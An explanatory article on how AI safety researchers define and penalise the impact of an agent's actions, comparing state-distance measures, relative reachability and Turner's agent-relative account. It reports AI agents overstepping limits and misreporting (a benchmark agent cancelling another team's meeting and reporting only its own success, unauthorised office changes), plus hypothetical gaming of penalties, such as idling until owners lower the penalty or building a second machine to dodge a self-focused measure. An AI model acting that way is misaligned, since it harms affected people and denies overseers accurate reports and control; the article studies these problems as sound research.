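# Agent-relative and state-based definitions of impact

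## What a definition of impact is for

In AI safety research, the impact of an event or action is how big a deal it is. Since about 2012, researchers have tried to turn that everyday judgement into a number, mainly so they could instruct a machine to keep the number small. They still disagree about what the number should measure.

The amount of physical change in an event can differ greatly from how big people judge the event to be. When a politician who has sought an office for twenty years is sworn in, very little matter moves. A nuclear war burns cities and spreads soot through the upper atmosphere. Yet most people would call both events big, and to the politician the swearing-in may be as big as the war. If impact is the amount of physical change, the politician is wrong by many orders of magnitude, so a definition that accepts the politician's judgment must be based on something else.

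Definitions of impact are either state-based or agent-relative. A state-based definition equates impact with the difference between two world states, each a full description of how things are at one moment in some chosen vocabulary. An agent-relative definition equates impact with the change in what some agent, human or machine, can achieve. On an agent-relative definition, taking the oath of office has a large impact on a politician, because an officeholder can do many things that a candidate cannot. A war has a large impact on nearly everyone it reaches, because it kills people and leaves the survivors able to achieve very little.

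Applied to impact, "agent-relative" means only that the size of an event depends on whose abilities one looks at. Moral philosophers use the term differently, for things like reasons and principles. A parent's reason to look after her own child is agent-relative, roughly because it refers back to the person who has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reasons for Action* lists three main ways of drawing the distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons, and *Normative Reasons and the Agent-neutral/Relative Dichotomy* adds that philosophers disagree about what kind of thing the distinction applies to.

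### The side-effects problem

Researchers wanted a definition of impact because they worried about incomplete instructions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave an example that later work kept using, in which a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and nobody can list every possible harm. A goal that covers one aspect of a large environment leaves the machine indifferent to all the others, so even without malice or malfunction, it will accept a major disruption for a tiny gain on its task.

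The older remedy was to list the forbidden harms. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) traces this approach to a 1994 proposal by Weld and Etzioni and judges it laborious, brittle and unlikely to scale. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) uses deliberately extreme examples to argue that the list must also grow as the machine becomes more capable. A machine told to filter spam from an account could shut down the whole internet, and one told to rid a patient of cancer could kill her. A designer who rules out killing must then think of imprisonment, lost happiness and lost liberty.

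Stuart Armstrong had sketched an alternative in early 2012, in a post on the discussion site LessWrong called *The mathematics of reduced impact*. He observed that when people face an uncontrolled superintelligent machine, its goal is the most important fact about their future. For example, the winner of the next US presidential election hardly matters if the machine is about to fill the universe with paperclips. Armstrong reasoned that if a machine instead has reduced impact, its goal is not especially important, and a world in which it never existed would look much like the actual one. A designer who could write that condition down would not need to specify what people value.

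Amodei and colleagues gave two reasons why penalizing change in general should help prevent harm. They argued that side effects are probably bad on average, since they disturb a status quo that may already reflect human preferences, and that side effects are similar across tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) makes the same argument in terms of reward, splitting the ideal reward into a part specific to the task and a part about how to behave in the environment whatever the task. Designers tend to get the environmental part wrong because it covers everything they were not thinking about. A penalty on large changes roughly approximates that part, since people have largely arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. The argument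 works poorly when the status quo itself needs to change, as when a house is on fire.

The cleaning robot of 2016 was fictional, but language models that act through software tools now produce the same kind of side effects in offices. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of 11 models on 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks. Of the runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% also included a change the user had not authorised, such as commenting on an internal ticket when asked only to answer a customer. Much of that figure comes from deliberately ambiguous requests, where the test counts any change made before a clarifying question as a violation. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, the share was 4.1%.

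Rates were far higher when the agent's task conflicted with another task. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models tasks that needed a resource another task was already using. In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished its own task and wrecked the other. One agent, asked to book a room for a client meeting, found the only suitable room taken by a team's recurring meeting, cancelled that meeting, and reported only that the booking had succeeded. Telling agents to leave existing tasks alone lowered the rate, but not to zero. Every case in the benchmark involved a conflict, so the 44.5% figure does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary work.

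Neither test weights what it counts by importance. The office test counts a stray ticket comment and the cancellation of a whole series of meetings equally, as unauthorised changes. A definition of impact would have to provide the weights.

### States, actions, rewards and values

Most proposals use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. The example of the robot with the box is enough to introduce these terms.

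A *state*, s, records where the robot, the box and the vase are. An *action*, a, is something the robot can do in a state: step forward, step aside, or leave its motors still for a moment. The last of these is the *do-nothing action*, ∅. Many researchers measure impact by comparing what the robot does with what would have happened had it done nothing. A *policy*, π, is a rule that picks an action in every state. The *reward* is a number the robot receives at each step, here 1 on the step when the box arrives and 0 on all others. The *discount*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the longer they take to come. With γ = 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth.

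*Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the usual definitions of two further quantities. The *value of a state*, V(s), is the total discounted reward the robot can expect from s onward if it follows a given policy. The *value of an action*, Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward it can expect if it performs a in s and then follows the policy. V\* and Q\* are the values under the best possible policy.

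Suppose the straight route takes three steps and breaks the vase on the second, while the detour takes five steps and breaks nothing. The reward is worth 0.9² = 0.81 on the straight route, where it comes after two steps of delay, and 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, on the detour. So V\* at the start and Q\* for stepping forward are both 0.81, and Q\* for stepping aside is about 0.66. Q\* for doing nothing is about 0.73, since the robot wastes one step and then goes straight. None of these values depends on whether the vase breaks, which is a simple example of the side-effects problem.

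V\* is also the basis of agent-relative definitions, where it is called *attainable utility*. It measures how well an agent can expect to do at a given goal from its current state.

### Reward minus λ times impact

The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty, so that the machine maximises

reward − λ × impact,

where λ (lambda) is a number, zero or greater, that the designer chooses. Armstrong had the machine maximise U − R, utility minus a penalty, in his 2013 post *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, and he and Levinstein later wrote U = u − μR, with μ in the place of λ. Amodei and colleagues called the penalty an "impact regularizer", after the terms that machine-learning engineers add to a training objective to discourage extreme solutions. Lindner and colleagues fill in the impact term as a deviation d between the actual state and a *baseline* b, the situation with which one compares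 the actual one. Attainable utility preservation, which charges an agent for changing its ability to achieve a set of stand-in goals, has the same overall form.

The size of λ determines how much task reward the robot will give up to avoid a unit of impact. Suppose the penalty in the box example is 1 when the vase breaks and 0.5 when the box arrives, because moving the box is also a change, and that penalties are discounted like rewards. The straight route then has a value of 0.81 − 1.305λ, the detour about 0.656 − 0.328λ, and standing still forever 0. If λ is below about 0.16, the robot takes the straight route and breaks the vase. If λ is between about 0.16 and 2, it takes the detour. Above 2, it never moves, because the penalty for even a careful delivery is larger than the reward.

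Armstrong's 2013 post describes three outcomes for a machine that builds paperclips: it does nothing, makes a paperclip or two, or reorganises the universe. He wanted to weight the impact penalty so that the machine would only just act. He also warned that if the weighting could be adjusted, the machine might deliberately stay idle until its owners lowered the penalty.

A large enough reward could still outweigh the penalty for a large impact. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore put a ceiling on u that is fairly easy to get close to, and put no ceiling on the penalty R. If doing nothing carries no penalty, a machine that can gain at most 1 from its task will not knowingly accept a penalty greater than 1.

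Penalising harm can also make agents less helpful. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports a trial in which language-model agents do one another favours, some of which damage the work of an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the harm rate from 43.9% to 24.1% in cases designed to tempt the agents. It also cut the share of favours that the agents did from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success of those who asked for help fell by the same amount, so some of the reduction in harm came from agents helping less.

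That trial, though, penalised harm that the experimenters had already identified. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does the same. Its formula subtracts β times a harm rate, measured against a reference action, from the outcome of a decision such as whether to operate on a patient. A designer who can recognise harm should penalise it directly. Impact measures are for designers who cannot list the harms in advance, so what gets penalised depends on how they define impact, the term that λ multiplies.

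### Describing and constraining

A definition of impact can describe what people find to be a big deal, or it can be used to constrain a machine. Alex Turner, whose 2019 essay series *Reframing Impact* made the case for an agent-relative definition, treated three questions separately: why people think some things are big deals, why capable AI systems would by default have an incentive to affect people catastrophically, and how one might build systems without that incentive. One can test a descriptive definition by comparing it with people's judgements about particular cases. Testing a constraint means working out what a machine would do if it maximised reward minus a penalty proportional to impact, as defined.

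A definition of impact can fail to describe what people mean by the word and still work as a constraint on a machine. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed tracking millions or billions of miscellaneous variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and penalising the machine for shifting their probabilities. The list is useless as a description of impact, since a coup's effect on the air over Dhaka is not why people think it is a big deal. But the list was meant to be so varied that no plan for taking over the world could leave all of it undisturbed, and one could judge it a success by that standard.

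In the politician's case, a definition that scores the oath as highly as the war may describe the politician's feelings perfectly. But designers would not install it in a machine as it stands, because a machine that gave one career the same weight as a nuclear war would be a poor safeguard against wars. Welcome events raise a similar difficulty. A cure for a common disease is a very big deal, so a machine that avoided all big deals would avoid finding one. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that there is no need to prevent a side effect that everyone likes.

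The two jobs also differ in that people judge events, while a penalty has to apply to a machine's actions. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day. It serves him apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice partly as a result, and Alice wins a very close race. Her victory is a big event, but they hold that the breakfast should count as low impact, because many small things could have swung such an election and the AI could not have predicted the result.

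Unlike a description, a constraint must also hold up when a capable machine searches for ways around it. In a comment on Armstrong's 2012 post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, objected that a huge penalty over the state of the world was likely to produce a machine that exerts a great deal of power, since it might deploy vast technology just to force events back onto the course they would otherwise have taken. Another commenter replied that a machine with a bounded task reward can always do nothing, and will do so if the vast technology itself incurs a large enough penalty. The reply is sound if doing nothing incurs only a small penalty under the chosen measure. Neither argument depends on whether the measure matches human intuition.

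### What anyone defining impact must choose

The most basic choice is whether to measure the state of the world or what agents can do in it. A state-based definition then needs a vocabulary for describing states and a notion of distance between them. In his 2012 post, Armstrong compared the name of the next US president with the name of a plant in his garden. The two are equal to anyone who tracks every physical detail, because either one soon alters the positions of particles everywhere, yet the president's name seems far more important. An agent-relative definition has to specify which goals count, and whether a gain in ability is as much of an impact as a loss.

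An agent-relative definition also has to specify for whom an event has impact. *Deducing Impact* (Turner, 2019) gives the example of a traffic jam, which matters a lot to commuters who are running late and to almost nobody else. The oath has a large impact on the politician, a smaller one on a voter and perhaps none on a farmer on another continent, so a single figure for its impact requires somebody to decide whose abilities to include and how to weight them.

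Finally, a definition of impact needs a baseline for comparison. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the usual choice in the side-effects literature as a scenario in which the agent takes no action. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, distinguish three versions: the world as it was when the agent started, the world as it would be had the agent never acted, and the world as it will be if the agent stops acting now. When people judge impact, the baseline is often what they expected. Turner observes that learning the sun will not explode would be a very big deal to people who had grown up expecting it to, but would mean nothing to everyone else. Similarly, the politician's oath is a huge change compared with losing the election, but a very small one compared with the evening before, when the votes were in and the date was fixed.

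## Measuring impact as distance between world states

To measure impact as a distance, a designer chooses features that describe the world, decides how much each one counts, and compares two descriptions. One describes the actual world. The other describes the baseline, which for now can be the world as it would have been without the event. Naiff and Goel treat each feature as a function φ that takes a state and returns a number, such as a temperature, or 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The simplest way to combine N features is to add up the differences, each multiplied by a weight w:

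d(s, s′) = w₁|φ₁(s) − φ₁(s′)| + … + w_N|φ_N(s) − φ_N(s′)|

Here s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state, and the weights add up to 1. If every feature is a yes/no question and the weights are equal, d is the share of questions whose answers differ between the two states.

### The office and the war in numbers

The politician's oath and the nuclear war are easier to compare in a small invented world. It has 100 equally weighted yes/no features, of which 80 describe stars that nobody can reach and 20 describe Earth. Taking office changes one feature, a nuclear war changes 15 of the Earth features, and a remote process that rearranges the stars changes all 80 star features. A candidate for the office has 16 possible goals and can achieve 4 of them before any of this happens.

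| Event | Features changed | Distance | Goals the candidate can achieve afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The candidate takes office | 1 | 0.01 | 16 |
| Nuclear war | 15 | 0.15 | 1 |
| The stars are reshuffled | 80 | 0.80 | 4 |

All of these numbers are stipulated rather than measured, and other choices would give other distances. Readers can use the numbers to redo the arithmetic and see how each definition handles the same three events.

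Measured by distance, the war has 15 times the impact of the oath. Many bystanders would accept that comparison, but the candidate would not. The reshuffling has more than five times the impact of the war, although it doesn't affect what anyone can do. The distance calculation doesn't use the last column of the table.

The rule for combining the features matters too. Naiff and Goel's example uses the largest change in any single feature instead of the sum. If all features are yes/no, the largest change is 1 for all three events, so the rule cannot distinguish them. The rule needs features that can change by different amounts, and then someone has to decide how many degrees of warming equal one point on a stock index, which amounts to choosing weights.

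### Comparing forecasts instead of states

Armstrong and Levinstein compared probabilities. Their list of miscellaneous variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, sorts possible worlds into cells, and two worlds share a cell if every variable on the list has the same value in both. X is the event that the AI is turned on, and ¬X is the event that it is not. The penalty is the largest gap, over all cells V, between the probabilities of that cell in the two cases:

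R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

Comparing forecasts instead of final states helps an impact measure handle chaotic effects. On the podcast AXRP (2021), host Daniel Filan raised a puzzle with Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who works on side effects. A butterfly's wingbeat may change all of the weather a year later, and so may deliberately steering a hurricane into a city. Comparing final states shows a large difference in both cases. Comparing forecasts separates them, because the wingbeat barely changes the odds of a hurricane, while the steering makes one nearly certain.

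This solution works only as long as the agent cannot predict the effects of small movements. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent with a powerful enough physics engine would foresee detailed consequences of its ordinary movements, and that penalizing all of them would discourage it from moving. They don't recommend making the agent worse at forecasting, since it needs forecasts to avoid real harm.

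R also doesn't depend on how far apart two cells are. If turning on the AI is certain to move the world from one cell to another, R is 1 whether the cells differ in one variable or in a billion. The three events in the invented world would all score 1 if each were certain to follow from turning on the AI. This may not matter much for a penalty meant to catch a machine before it makes sweeping changes, but it makes R a poor measure of how big a deal an event is.

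The same paper proposes a measure that seems to need no weights. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine a nineteenth-century Londoner of whom no record remains, and who therefore probably had very little impact. They suggest measuring an AI's impact by how much data about the later world an ideal reasoner would need to tell, at odds of about ten to one, whether the AI had been turned on. The less data needed, the larger the impact. In the invented world, an investigator who checked features at random would need about 50 checks on average to find the trace of the oath, about 6 for the war, and between 1 and 2 for the stars. The ranking is the same as before because checking at random amounts to giving every feature the same weight.

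### Whitelisting changes in objects

Turner himself began with a state-based definition. In June 2018, he posted *Worrying about the Vase* under the name TurnTrout. He argued against measuring impact by how far particles move, because random events across the universe would dominate the total and repairing a vase would count as much as breaking one. He proposed describing the world as a set of objects and penalizing any change of an object into something else.

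The agent assigns probabilities to what each object might be. Before a collision, it might give an object on the table a probability of 0.95 of being a vase and 0.05 of being a pile of shards, and afterwards 0.02 and 0.98. A probability of 0.93 has then moved from "vase" to "shards", and the penalty is proportional to that amount. The designer exempts acceptable changes by putting them on a *whitelist*, which the agent can learn from examples. Each entry applies in only one direction, so the whitelist can exempt mending a vase without exempting breaking one. Turner also sketched a version without named classes, in which a learned model represents objects as points in a space and the penalty depends on how far an observed change is from the nearest whitelisted one.

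A nuclear war turns buildings into rubble and people into corpses, so it would incur an enormous penalty. The oath would incur none, since the politician is still a person and the capitol is still a building. Turner recognized this general weakness, noting that an agent could pass a powerful magnet over a hard drive without penalty because a wiped drive is still a drive. A political office, like the data on the drive, consists of what people have recorded and agreed, which a list of objects leaves out.

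The method also depends on the agent's vocabulary staying fixed. Turner gives the example of an agent penalized for breaking up a tile floor. If the agent comes to see the floor as a collection of separate tiles, removing a tile no longer turns one kind of object into another, so the penalty disappears.

### Relative reachability

According to an article from the Future of Life Institute, penalties based on distance from the default outcome don't account for which states the agent can still reach. Such a penalty can treat moving a vase to a shelf the same as smashing it, because the vase is no longer on the table in either case. An older approach penalised only losing the ability to return to the starting state. Once an agent has broken an egg for an omelette, it can't return to that state, so the penalty gives it no reason to avoid breaking anything else.

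Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed counting how much harder it has become to reach each possible state. They define the reachability R(s; x) of state x from state s as the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can give, where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get there and γ is a discount. A state has reachability 1 from itself and 0 from anywhere that has no route to it. *Relative reachability* is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline s′:

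d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every state x, and |S| is the number of states. The "max" discards gains, so a state that has become easier to reach does not make up for one that has become harder to reach.

Suppose there are only three states: the vase is on the table, on the shelf, or broken. In one step, a robot can move the vase between the table and the shelf, or break it in either place, but nobody can mend it. With γ = 0.9, the reachabilities are as follows.

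| Starting from | Table | Shelf | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table (the baseline) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shelf | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Broken | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Moving the vase to the shelf reduces the reachability of "table" by 0.1 and of nothing else, so its impact is 0.1/3, or about 0.03. Breaking the vase reduces the reachability of "table" by 1 and of "shelf" by 0.9, so its impact is 1.9/3, or about 0.63. A distance based on the single feature "the vase is on the table" would be 1 for both actions.

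Krakovna and colleagues wanted a measure on which breaking a hundred vases is worse than breaking one. Theirs has this property, but each additional broken vase adds half as much impact as the one before. If we ignore how long things take, breaking one vase in a room of a hundred, each either intact or broken, puts half of all possible states out of reach, for an impact of 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75, and breaking ten gives about 0.999, so the remaining ninety together add less than 0.001. A robot that had already broken ten would therefore have little reason to be careful with the rest.

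Relative reachability is partly agent-relative, because the states that can still be reached depend on the agent. A robot may be unable to repair a broken vase that a restorer could fix in an afternoon. Krakovna described the measure on AXRP as a comparison of the options an agent has after acting with those it would have had if it had done nothing. Her paper with Orseau and others uses the same general formula for relative reachability and attainable utility, a weighted sum of differences in value, taken over states for the former and over goals for the latter. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, a follow-up by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, moves further toward an agent-relative definition by rewarding an agent for staying able to complete tasks it might get later.

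The measure remains state-based because each state describes the whole world and every state gets equal weight, whether or not anyone would ever want to bring it about. Suppose people in the invented world can set each of the 20 Earth features either way, so that 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, states are within reach. If the war fixes 15 of those features permanently, only 32 states remain reachable and 1,048,544 are lost. If the stars are reshuffled, all 1,048,576 are lost, because every one of them included the old arrangement of the stars, which nobody can restore. The reshuffling therefore still scores slightly higher than the war. The oath scores 0 if the officeholder can resign, because it puts no state out of reach and the formula doesn't count any states it adds.

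Turner's 2018 post raised the same difficulty in terms of physics. Because of entropy, the universe may never be able to return to its exact earlier configuration. One remedy, which Krakovna mentioned on the podcast, is to measure the reachability of sets of states, such as all the states in which the vase is intact, wherever the stars are. But someone then has to decide which differences to ignore, which again requires choosing features.

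Relative reachability also takes a lot of computation. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, note that the work of naively estimating reachability between all pairs of states grows with the square of the number of states. For the million or so Earth states above, that is about a trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a smaller set of representative states in practice, which again requires choosing the states.

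### Repairing the distance

The plain feature distance gave too much weight to the stars and may have given too little to the oath. A defender might want to change these results, and there are three obvious repairs.

A designer can change the weights, giving 0 to each star feature, 15 to the feature for holding office, and 1 to each of the other 19 Earth features. The oath and the war then both have a distance of 15/34, or 0.44. The candidate might be satisfied with this, but the 15 came only from the candidate's verdict. A farmer on another continent would have given the office a weight of 1 or less. When two events change different features, a designer can choose weights that produce any ratio between their distances, so getting the desired ratio does not explain why the events matter.

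*Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow* (Kroedel and Huber, 2014) discusses a related problem in philosophy. On David Lewis's account, the truth of a claim about what would have happened depends on the overall similarity between possible worlds, which in turn depends on many separate aspects of similarity. Kroedel and Huber argue that a rule for combining these aspects should meet certain plausible constraints, and that Arrow's impossibility theorem, originally a result about combining voters' rankings, then applies to it. A weighted sum avoids the theorem because it uses more than rankings, but someone has to choose the weights, which set how much change in one feature is equivalent to a given change in another.

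The weights for comparing states would likely come from people, which brings human values into the measure. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning a weight for each state from human feedback. Another method, which Turner and his co-authors attribute to Shah and others, takes clues from how people have left their surroundings. If a room contains intact vases, people must have taken the trouble to avoid them, so a robot should too.

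Naiff and Goel reply that this may require only a small part of human values, since people agree more about impact than about what is good. They write that Gandhi and Hitler would agree that invading Poland was impactful, whatever they thought of the invasion. That seems right for invasions, but people disagree about how big an event the oath is. For such disagreements, Naiff and Goel suggest a cautious rule that treats an act as impactful if it is impactful to anyone, but in a large population nearly every act is impactful to someone.

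A more modest fix is to leave out the stars. The oath then has a distance of 1/20, the war 15/20, and the reshuffling 0. This removes the strangest result without consulting anyone's preferences. But the reason for leaving out the stars is that nobody can reach them, which is a fact about what agents can do. Leaving things out because they are remote or inanimate would not work as well. Naiff and Goel retell a case of Armstrong's in which an AI realises that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. A list of natural macroscopic features would include the planets, since they are large and familiar.

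The remaining repair is to choose better features. Lindner and colleagues illustrate a poor choice with an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It would choose a reaction that gives off a little toxic waste over one that gives off a lot of oxygen. Raising λ would make the AI shut down the plant before it made the waste any safer. Replacing "mass of waste" with "mass of toxic waste" solves the problem, but "toxic" means harmful to living things that someone wants to protect.

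A designer could add features to capture the effect of the oath, such as who can sign laws, who commands the army and who appoints judges. With 14 such features added, taking office would change 15 features, as many as the war. But each added feature describes something an officeholder can do. The distance now matches the candidate's view because the designer has written the candidate's new powers into the description of the world.

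Changing the vocabulary used to describe worlds can change the ranking, even when the new vocabulary adds no information. Suppose we describe a world by whether the candidate holds office and whether there is a war, and measure distance by counting the answers that change. If both answers start as "no", taking office changes one answer, and taking office while a war breaks out changes two. Suppose we now replace the question about war with "Do the two original questions have the same answer?" The answers to either pair of questions determine the answers to the other, so no information is gained or lost. But taking office alone now changes two answers, while taking office together with a war changes only one.

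Philosophers of science face the same problem when they try to measure how close a false theory is to the truth. Raclavský, in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, argues against David Miller's demand that such a measure give the same result after translation into another vocabulary. If Raclavský is right, it is acceptable for a measure of distance to depend on its concepts, but a designer who uses one for impact should be able to justify those concepts. Including every possible yes/no feature would not avoid the need to choose, because any two different states would then differ in exactly half of the features, and every change would have the same impact.

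Krakovna said on AXRP that it was probably impossible to build an impact measure that is both useful and independent of human values. She said values could enter through the representation of the world and the weights on different options. She did not see this as a reason to give up, and suggested that keeping the low-impact part of a reward function separate might make it easier to interpret.

### What a state distance does well

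The designer's values shape the choice of features and weights, but once these are fixed, applying the measure requires only two descriptions of the world and no model of anyone's goals. This can make a distance easy to use. In *All's Well That Ends Well*, Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022) studied a method that penalizes an agent at each step for increasing the distance from the baseline and rewards it for reducing that distance. They proved that, with suitable discounting, the intermediate penalties and rewards cancel, so the total depends only on the agent's final impact. An agent that opens a door and later closes it receives no overall penalty. The method also works with learning algorithms that have no model of their environment, whereas Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect simulator to compute their baselines.

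An observer can check a distance, because two auditors with the same list of features, baseline and records will get the same number. But they might argue at length about how many goals the candidate can achieve in office, and the candidate may have reasons to understate that number. Armstrong and Levinstein's variables don't need careful definitions, because their purpose is to help tell worlds apart. The closing figure of the Shanghai stock exchange, for example, can be defined as whatever signal comes down a particular wire, and that signal can serve this purpose even in a world without a stock exchange.

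A feature distance also counts a change no matter who causes it. Naiff and Goel contrast this with measures of what a particular agent can do, which they call *indexical*. An AI that must not increase its own power might build a second machine and let that machine become powerful, while the AI's own score barely changes. If the second machine then rearranged the world, the feature distance would count the whole change.

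A distance can register damage before anyone knows that it matters. Suppose waste leaks into an aquifer that nobody has drilled. If the purity of that water is one of the 20 Earth features, the distance rises by 0.01 on the day of the leak. The number of goals the candidate can achieve stays at 4, and may never change if none of the 16 goals needs the water. An ideal forecaster who considered everyone's goals, including those of people not yet born, might catch the loss, but an actual forecaster could easily miss it. The distance registers the leak only if the designer includes groundwater in the list of features, which is a good reason to make the list long and varied. Naiff and Goel add that a feature can be useful even if nobody cares about it for its own sake. Their example is the moon, whose disappearance would count as a large impact because of its consequences.

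## The argument that impact happens to agents

A feature distance gives an event the same value regardless of who is evaluating it. In 2019 Turner argued that how big a deal an event is always depends on somebody's goals and situation, although he had proposed a state-based measure himself the year before. His series *Reframing Impact* makes the case mainly through thought experiments in which readers judge how big a deal the same event is from several points of view.

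### Pebbles, torture and an asteroid

XYZ is a robot from the planet Pebblia, whose inhabitants, the Pebblehoarders, morally value collections of pebbles. One day all the pebbles turn into blocks of obsidian, which the Pebblehoarders consider worthless. Unless XYZ knows how to make more pebbles, it has lost everything it cares about. A human who hears the news would probably think first about relations with the Pebblehoarders.

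Turner's premise is that the event really is a catastrophe for XYZ and a minor matter for the human. If so, no single distance can match both judgements, because both compare the same two worlds, before and after the event. A defender of distances can reply that XYZ and the human agree that Pebblia has changed enormously but disagree about how much the event matters. This keeps one distance for everyone, but that distance no longer measures how big a deal the event is to anyone in particular, which was Turner's question. Weighting the features differently for XYZ and for the human would match both judgements, but only by copying each judge's goals into the weights, as with the politician's oath.

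In another case, people on Earth learn that humans on the far-off planet Iniron have become victims of torture, and they feel a pull to help. XYZ does not care, even if it is standing on Iniron, because no pebbles are at stake. So an agent's distance from an event does not determine whether the event is a big deal to it.

The Iniron example also separates an event from the news of it. If the torture began long ago, very little changes in the world on the day people hear about it, and one reader of the series could not see how to reconcile Turner's idea with that. Both sides can answer by comparing people's beliefs before and after the news. A state-based theorist would compare the worlds people believed in, and would find a large difference in any feature that records suffering. Turner would compare how well people thought things could go by their own goals. The example therefore counts against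 measures of physical change, but not against measures of distance between believed states. The word "ability" also fits the example poorly. If no ship can reach Iniron, the news takes no ability away from anyone, but attainable utility still falls because it depends on everything a person cares about, including things outside her control.

The last case is an asteroid that hits Earth. It is a big deal to a human on Earth and to XYZ on Earth, since XYZ cannot hoard pebbles if it is destroyed. A human visiting Pebblia would still feel the loss, but XYZ at home on Pebblia would hardly mind. Turner makes a similar point with a supernova that destroys the Earth while an alien sleeps peacefully on a distant world. These disasters matter to agents with almost any goals, but only if the agents are where the disaster strikes.

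A plain distance measure works better for the asteroid than for the pebbles, since the strike is a large change on nearly any list of features. But it gives the wrong answer for XYZ on Pebblia. Giving less weight to features far from the observer would fix that, but the human on Pebblia, who is grieving for Earth, would get the same low figure as XYZ.

### Value impact and objective impact

Turner uses these cases to divide impact into two parts. *Value impact* matters only to agents with particular goals, and the loss of the pebbles is almost entirely value impact. *Objective impact* matters to agents in a given situation whatever their goals, because it changes their power. The asteroid has a large objective impact on anyone on Earth.

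Most events have both value impact and objective impact. In Turner's example, someone who gets a promotion may care about the new position for its own sake, which is value impact. The extra cash has objective impact because people can use cash for lots of things. Similarly, the politician who takes the oath gains an office wanted for twenty years, along with powers that would help with almost any programme. A voter who merely preferred the other candidate gets only value impact, at least at first. A nuclear war has both kinds, but the objective impact is overwhelming for the people it reaches.

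An impact can be "objective" without affecting everyone. Someone who finds $100 can do more, whatever her goals are, but nobody on the other side of the world is better off. An objective impact also doesn't have to matter for every possible goal. An agent that considers all outcomes equally good loses nothing when the asteroid hits. Turner sets such agents aside because they would hardly do anything, and because very few goals drawn at random in a reasonable way would be like theirs.

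Someone who defends distance-based measures can accept the division and reproduce it with features. A promotion changes both the position and the bank balance, and a designer could keep a separate list of widely useful resources, such as money, health and working infrastructure, and count changes to them as objective impact. The list might work well in practice, but its entries, like the features added for the politician's office, would describe what people can do, and the designer would have to choose new ones for another planet. One reader pointed out that cash would be useless on Pebblia if the locals traded in pebbles, and Turner agreed that a resource's importance depends heavily on context.

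The boundary between value impact and objective impact is not always sharp. Another reader had won a place on a PhD programme at Berkeley, which felt like a big deal. The reader didn't value being a Berkeley student for its own sake, but the place wouldn't have helped just any agent either. It helped with learning about AI alignment and seeing friends in the area. A $100 voucher for a video-game shop is similar if the owner can't pass it on, because it helps with only some goals. Turner answered that natural events affect either a very small or a very large share of possible agents, so the exact line rarely matters. The voucher and the PhD place look like exceptions, so it seems safer to treat value impact and objective impact as two ends of a scale, from events that affect a few goals to events that affect nearly all of them.

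### Changing one's mind about what exists

The cases so far show that judgements of impact vary with the judge, but each judge might still be comparing world states in some private way. Turner, posting as TurnTrout (2019), took up this possibility in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*. A person's *ontology* is her account of what kinds of things the world contains, such as cars, wheels or oxygen molecules. If the feeling of impact comes from comparing states, the comparison needs an ontology, which either changes with the person's own or stays fixed. Turner argues against both options.

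If the comparison depended on a person's ontology, confusion about what things are made of should also confuse their sense of what is a big deal. Turner asks readers to imagine that they have no idea what anything is made of but can still get through the day, and that they then receive a $20,000 bonus. He predicts that the bonus would feel exactly as big as it would now.

The prediction is plausible, and it makes it hard to believe that people sense changes in particles. It is a weaker objection to a distance built on ordinary features, because people who have never heard of atoms still know about money, rent and holidays, and comparing those features would give the same result before and after a physics course. A commenter called jollybard similarly objected that concepts like "cat" and "vase" get translated when an ontology changes and don't become meaningless. Turner replied that this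 was a big part of his own point. He thinks almost any ontology works if a person can use it to represent what she cares about, which she couldn't do with one that lumped everything into a single state.

If the comparison uses a fixed ontology, a person's feelings of impact should not change when they change their mind about what exists. Turner's counterexample is the *ontological crisis*, in which someone thinks hard about physics and concludes that there are only particles and that love therefore cannot exist. He had gone through such a crisis two years earlier and vividly remembered being unsure what was a big deal. He explains that a person in this condition does not know whether there is any utility to attain. His sense of impact returned to normal when the crisis ended.

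This is weaker evidence than the bonus, since it is one man's memory of one episode. A state-based theorist can also explain it. Someone who no longer knows how much love matters can't say how far a world with love is from one without it, so a distance with uncertain weights would become uncertain too. But the weights again record what the person cares about. A defender who adopts this explanation can still treat impact as a distance between states, but concedes most of what Turner wanted to show.

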